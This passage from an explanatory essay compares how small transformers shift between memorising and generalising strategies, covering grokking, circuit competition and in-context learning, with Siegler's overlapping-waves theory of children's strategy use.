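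Wurgaft and colleagues treated the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. They calculated the weights from a trade-off between fit and complexity:

log odds of memorising = γ × *N*^(1 − α) × advantage in fit − complexity penalty

Here *N* is the amount of training. The advantage in fit is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks. The penalty reflects how much more complex memorising is, since the network has to store the proportions in every urn. The researchers estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs and measuring the file size. They fitted only three numbers to the network's behaviour: α, γ, and an exponent that controls how much the file size matters.

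For a simple example, suppose that the first term is 0.1 × √*N* and the penalty is 10:

| Training steps | Advantage from fit | Complexity penalty | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 10 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 14,400 | 12 | 10 | 88% |
| 22,500 | 15 | 10 | 99.3% |

The simpler strategy dominates early, and the better-fitting one takes over as evidence accumulates. If more urns doubled the penalty to 20 and nothing else changed, the halfway point would move from 10,000 steps to 40,000, so generalisation would last four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time before memorising took over did grow faster than the number of tasks, although at the highest numbers of tasks memorising took over later than they had predicted.

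The formula resembles the free energy trade-off behind the LLC stages, but it gives each additional example less weight as training continues. The researchers fitted it to some combinations of training time and number of tasks, and it made accurate predictions for others. Across many variations in network width, sequence length and task size, it explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. In the classification task, it agreed with the networks 92 per cent of the time on average.

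These results don't show that the networks contain two separate mechanisms. The method uses only the networks' predictions, so a single mechanism whose output moved gradually from one pattern to the other could fit just as well. Wurgaft and colleagues also chose tasks on which two strategies explain nearly all of the networks' predictions, and they admit that the way they link file size to difficulty for a transformer is simplistic. The formula applies only after even simpler strategies, such as always predicting the average, have dropped out.

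### Earlier research with four algorithms

This approach grew out of a study with more strategies. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence followed one of a fixed set of tables that gave the probability of each symbol given the symbol before it.

A network could use how often each symbol or each pair of symbols had occurred. With either kind of information, it could look for a similar table from training or make an estimate from the current sequence alone. This gives four possible algorithms. To test whether a network used pairs, the researchers shuffled the sequence, which changes the pairs but not the frequencies of single symbols.

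A weighted average of the four algorithms matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly. With 64 tables, the network first based its estimates on single symbols, then on pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly began using pairs to find similar tables from training instead. Its loss fell smoothly throughout. With 128 tables and a different way of encoding positions, the network spent a long time using single symbols to find similar tables before it used pairs at all.

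Park and colleagues also examined the networks' internal numbers. They could reconstruct the training tables from these numbers when the network seemed to be relying on memory, but not when it seemed to be estimating from pairs in the sequence. This gives some reason to think that the algorithms describe what happens inside the networks as well as their output.

### Grokking as a gradual competition

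Memorising can also come first, as in grokking, where a network learns all its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly starts getting them right. A researcher who saw only the network's scores would probably describe two stages with a jump between them.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7 because the count starts again after 113. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right, but it generalised to the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums.

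The finished network turned addition into rotation. If each number is a position on a circle, adding a number means turning by the corresponding angle. A turn for 100 followed by a turn for 20 ends slightly past a full circle, at 7. The network used five different sizes of turn, and only the right answer fitted all five. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the components for these five turns from the output, and improved slightly when they removed everything else.

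They could then measure each mechanism at earlier checkpoints. They tested the generalising circuit by keeping only the five components, and the memorising circuit by removing those components and checking the model's performance on the sums from training.

| Period | Passes through the data | Generalising circuit | Memorising circuit | New sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Not yet in use | Learns the training sums | Poor |
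| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Grows | Contributes less to the training sums | Still poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps improving | Largely disappears | Improve quickly |

The score can lag behind gradual changes in the network's circuits. Suppose that, for a new sum, the generalising circuit adds 2 points to the right answer and the memorising circuit adds 10 to a wrong one. If these contributions change to 4 and 9, and then to 6 and 8, the network still gives the wrong answer. It gives the right one when they reach 8 and 7.

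All-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the sudden change, because the loss on new sums, which has no pass mark, also fell suddenly. During cleanup, the total size of the network's parameters shrank faster than before. Nanda and colleagues' results therefore show a long period of hidden growth followed by a fairly quick removal of the old mechanism, over 4,600 passes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same sequence with other mathematical operations.

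Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the generalising circuit replaces the memorising one. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The memorising circuit needs larger parameters with each extra example, while the generalising circuit uses one method for all of them. Above a certain number of examples, the generalising circuit can therefore give equally confident answers with smaller parameters, so weight decay favours it even though it takes longer to learn.

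Varma and colleagues used this explanation to make two predictions, which they then confirmed. When they continued training a network that had grokked on far fewer examples, it went back to memorising and did badly on new ones. They call this ungrokking. When the number of examples was close to the critical point, a network still had a mixture of both circuits at the end of training and got 83 per cent of new examples right, so the mixed state was not a brief transition between two stable ones.

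Researchers could also use ungrokking to test properly for hysteresis, by raising and lowering the number of training examples and checking whether networks switch to generalising at one number and back to memorising at a different one. If only the relative efficiency of the circuits matters, and training continues for long enough, the two numbers should be the same.

### Evidence from larger models

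Most of this evidence comes from very small networks trained on one artificial task. Some of it extends to larger language models, where the mechanisms are harder to separate.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models. Function vector heads represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as translating words into French. By disabling heads, they found that learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many function vector heads began as induction heads and changed their function during training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn the more complex one.

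Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. They tested ten checkpoints on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. The model generalised at different times in different areas. Its performance in mathematics and programming rose sharply only after it had fitted many more training examples than it needed for the other two.

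Li and colleagues also report jumps within smaller groups of questions, but their method makes jumps likely. They grouped test questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to get them consistently right, so each group's accuracy should rise around that point. Ten checkpoints are too few to show how fast the changes were. And since OLMoE saw most examples only about once, a low loss on an example need not mean that the model had memorised it. They acknowledge that earlier researchers might have counted this as generalisation.

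The evidence from inside the model is more useful. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many "experts", or separate groups of parameters. After the loss on some examples had levelled off, the routes that different examples took through the experts became more alike. This suggests that the model was still reorganising how it handled those examples, though it doesn't show two competing strategies.

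### How far networks match overlapping waves

Siegler's model makes four claims, and the evidence from networks is much stronger for some than for others.

Small networks can clearly have two strategies at once, but they may not use them the way children do in Siegler's simulation of addition. There, a child picks one strategy for each sum, perhaps counting on her fingers for one and retrieving the answer to the next. In Wurgaft and colleagues' account of networks, both strategies contribute to every prediction. This is closer to Schapiro and McClelland's account of the balance scale, in which a child gives some weight to distance on every problem. Singh and colleagues' average scores don't show which kind of mixture their network had. A score of 50 per cent with swapped labels could mean that both strategies affected every answer, or that each controlled the answers for half of the characters.

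Children tend to use the min strategy where it saves the most counting. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula doesn't include this kind of adjustment, since it weights a network's strategies the same way for every sequence at a given point in training. The formula's accuracy suggests that these networks adapted their choices to the sequence very little. Park and colleagues found that the dominant algorithm could change with sequence length, but that doesn't establish that the network used each algorithm where it worked best.

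The clearest evidence for adaptive choice comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that this training can teach a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems. To test for adaptive choice in ordinary pretraining, researchers could estimate the strategies' weights separately for each kind of problem and check whether the more accurate strategy gets more weight.

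Nobody programmed the clock network to use rotation, and the hybrid strategy surprised the people who found it, so in this sense networks discover strategies. They can also reuse parts of one strategy in another, as children do when they turn the shortcut sum into the min strategy. But a child's first use of a new strategy can be a single event on videotape, whereas a circuit forms over thousands of training steps. These studies also show nothing like the goal sketch in Shrager and Siegler's simulation, which rejects bad strategies before the simulation tries them.

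Gradual replacement is the best-supported claim, provided that "gradual" can include a fairly rapid change near the crossover. However, a network may lose its old strategy altogether. In Singh and colleagues' network, the first-layer heads changed function, so the network could no longer use in-context learning on this task. In Siegler's simulation, by contrast, counting can become less common without becoming any weaker. Similarly, a ten-year-old who retrieves the answer to 3 + 5 from memory can still count it out if asked.

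### How many strategies there are

Researchers decide what counts as a strategy in a network, as they do with children. Singh and colleagues could have missed the hybrid strategy without the test that put the right label next to the wrong character. Park and colleagues counted four algorithms, while Wurgaft and colleagues needed only two for a simpler task. A good fit shows that a list of strategies is useful, but another list might fit equally well.

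The measures of grokking have a related limitation. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, researchers usually work out the finished mechanism first and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. They can trace the growth of a strategy that survives, but could miss one that formed and disappeared during training. A psychologist who knew only how adults add could likewise miss children's use of the shortcut sum.

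Shared parts also make strategies harder to count. In-context learning and the hybrid strategy use the same second-layer heads, so Singh and colleagues could have described one strategy whose first step changes. Siegler's simulation of problems such as 18 + 5 − 5 led to a similar conclusion. In networks, researchers can at least replace one part and see which behaviours change. This explains the change better than naming the strategies does, though it doesn't settle how many there are.

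### Fading strategies and the stage criteria

These cases count most strongly against the criterion that mixed states are rare. Networks can spend much of their training between two strategies, and in semi-grokking they can end training there. The order of the strategies isn't fixed either, but depends on the data and the network's design. Memorising comes first in grokking but later in the studies of in-context learning.

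The strategies often differ in kind, since rotating around a circle is a different procedure from recalling a stored sum. The changes can look abrupt even though the training data stay the same, but measurements inside the network show a long build-up. Most of the networks learned only one task, so they can't be used to test coherence, and in OLMoE different subjects improved at different times. The evidence for independent causes is unusually good, because researchers can make a strategy last longer, bring an old one back, or keep two in balance by changing the number of tasks or examples, or by repeating an image.
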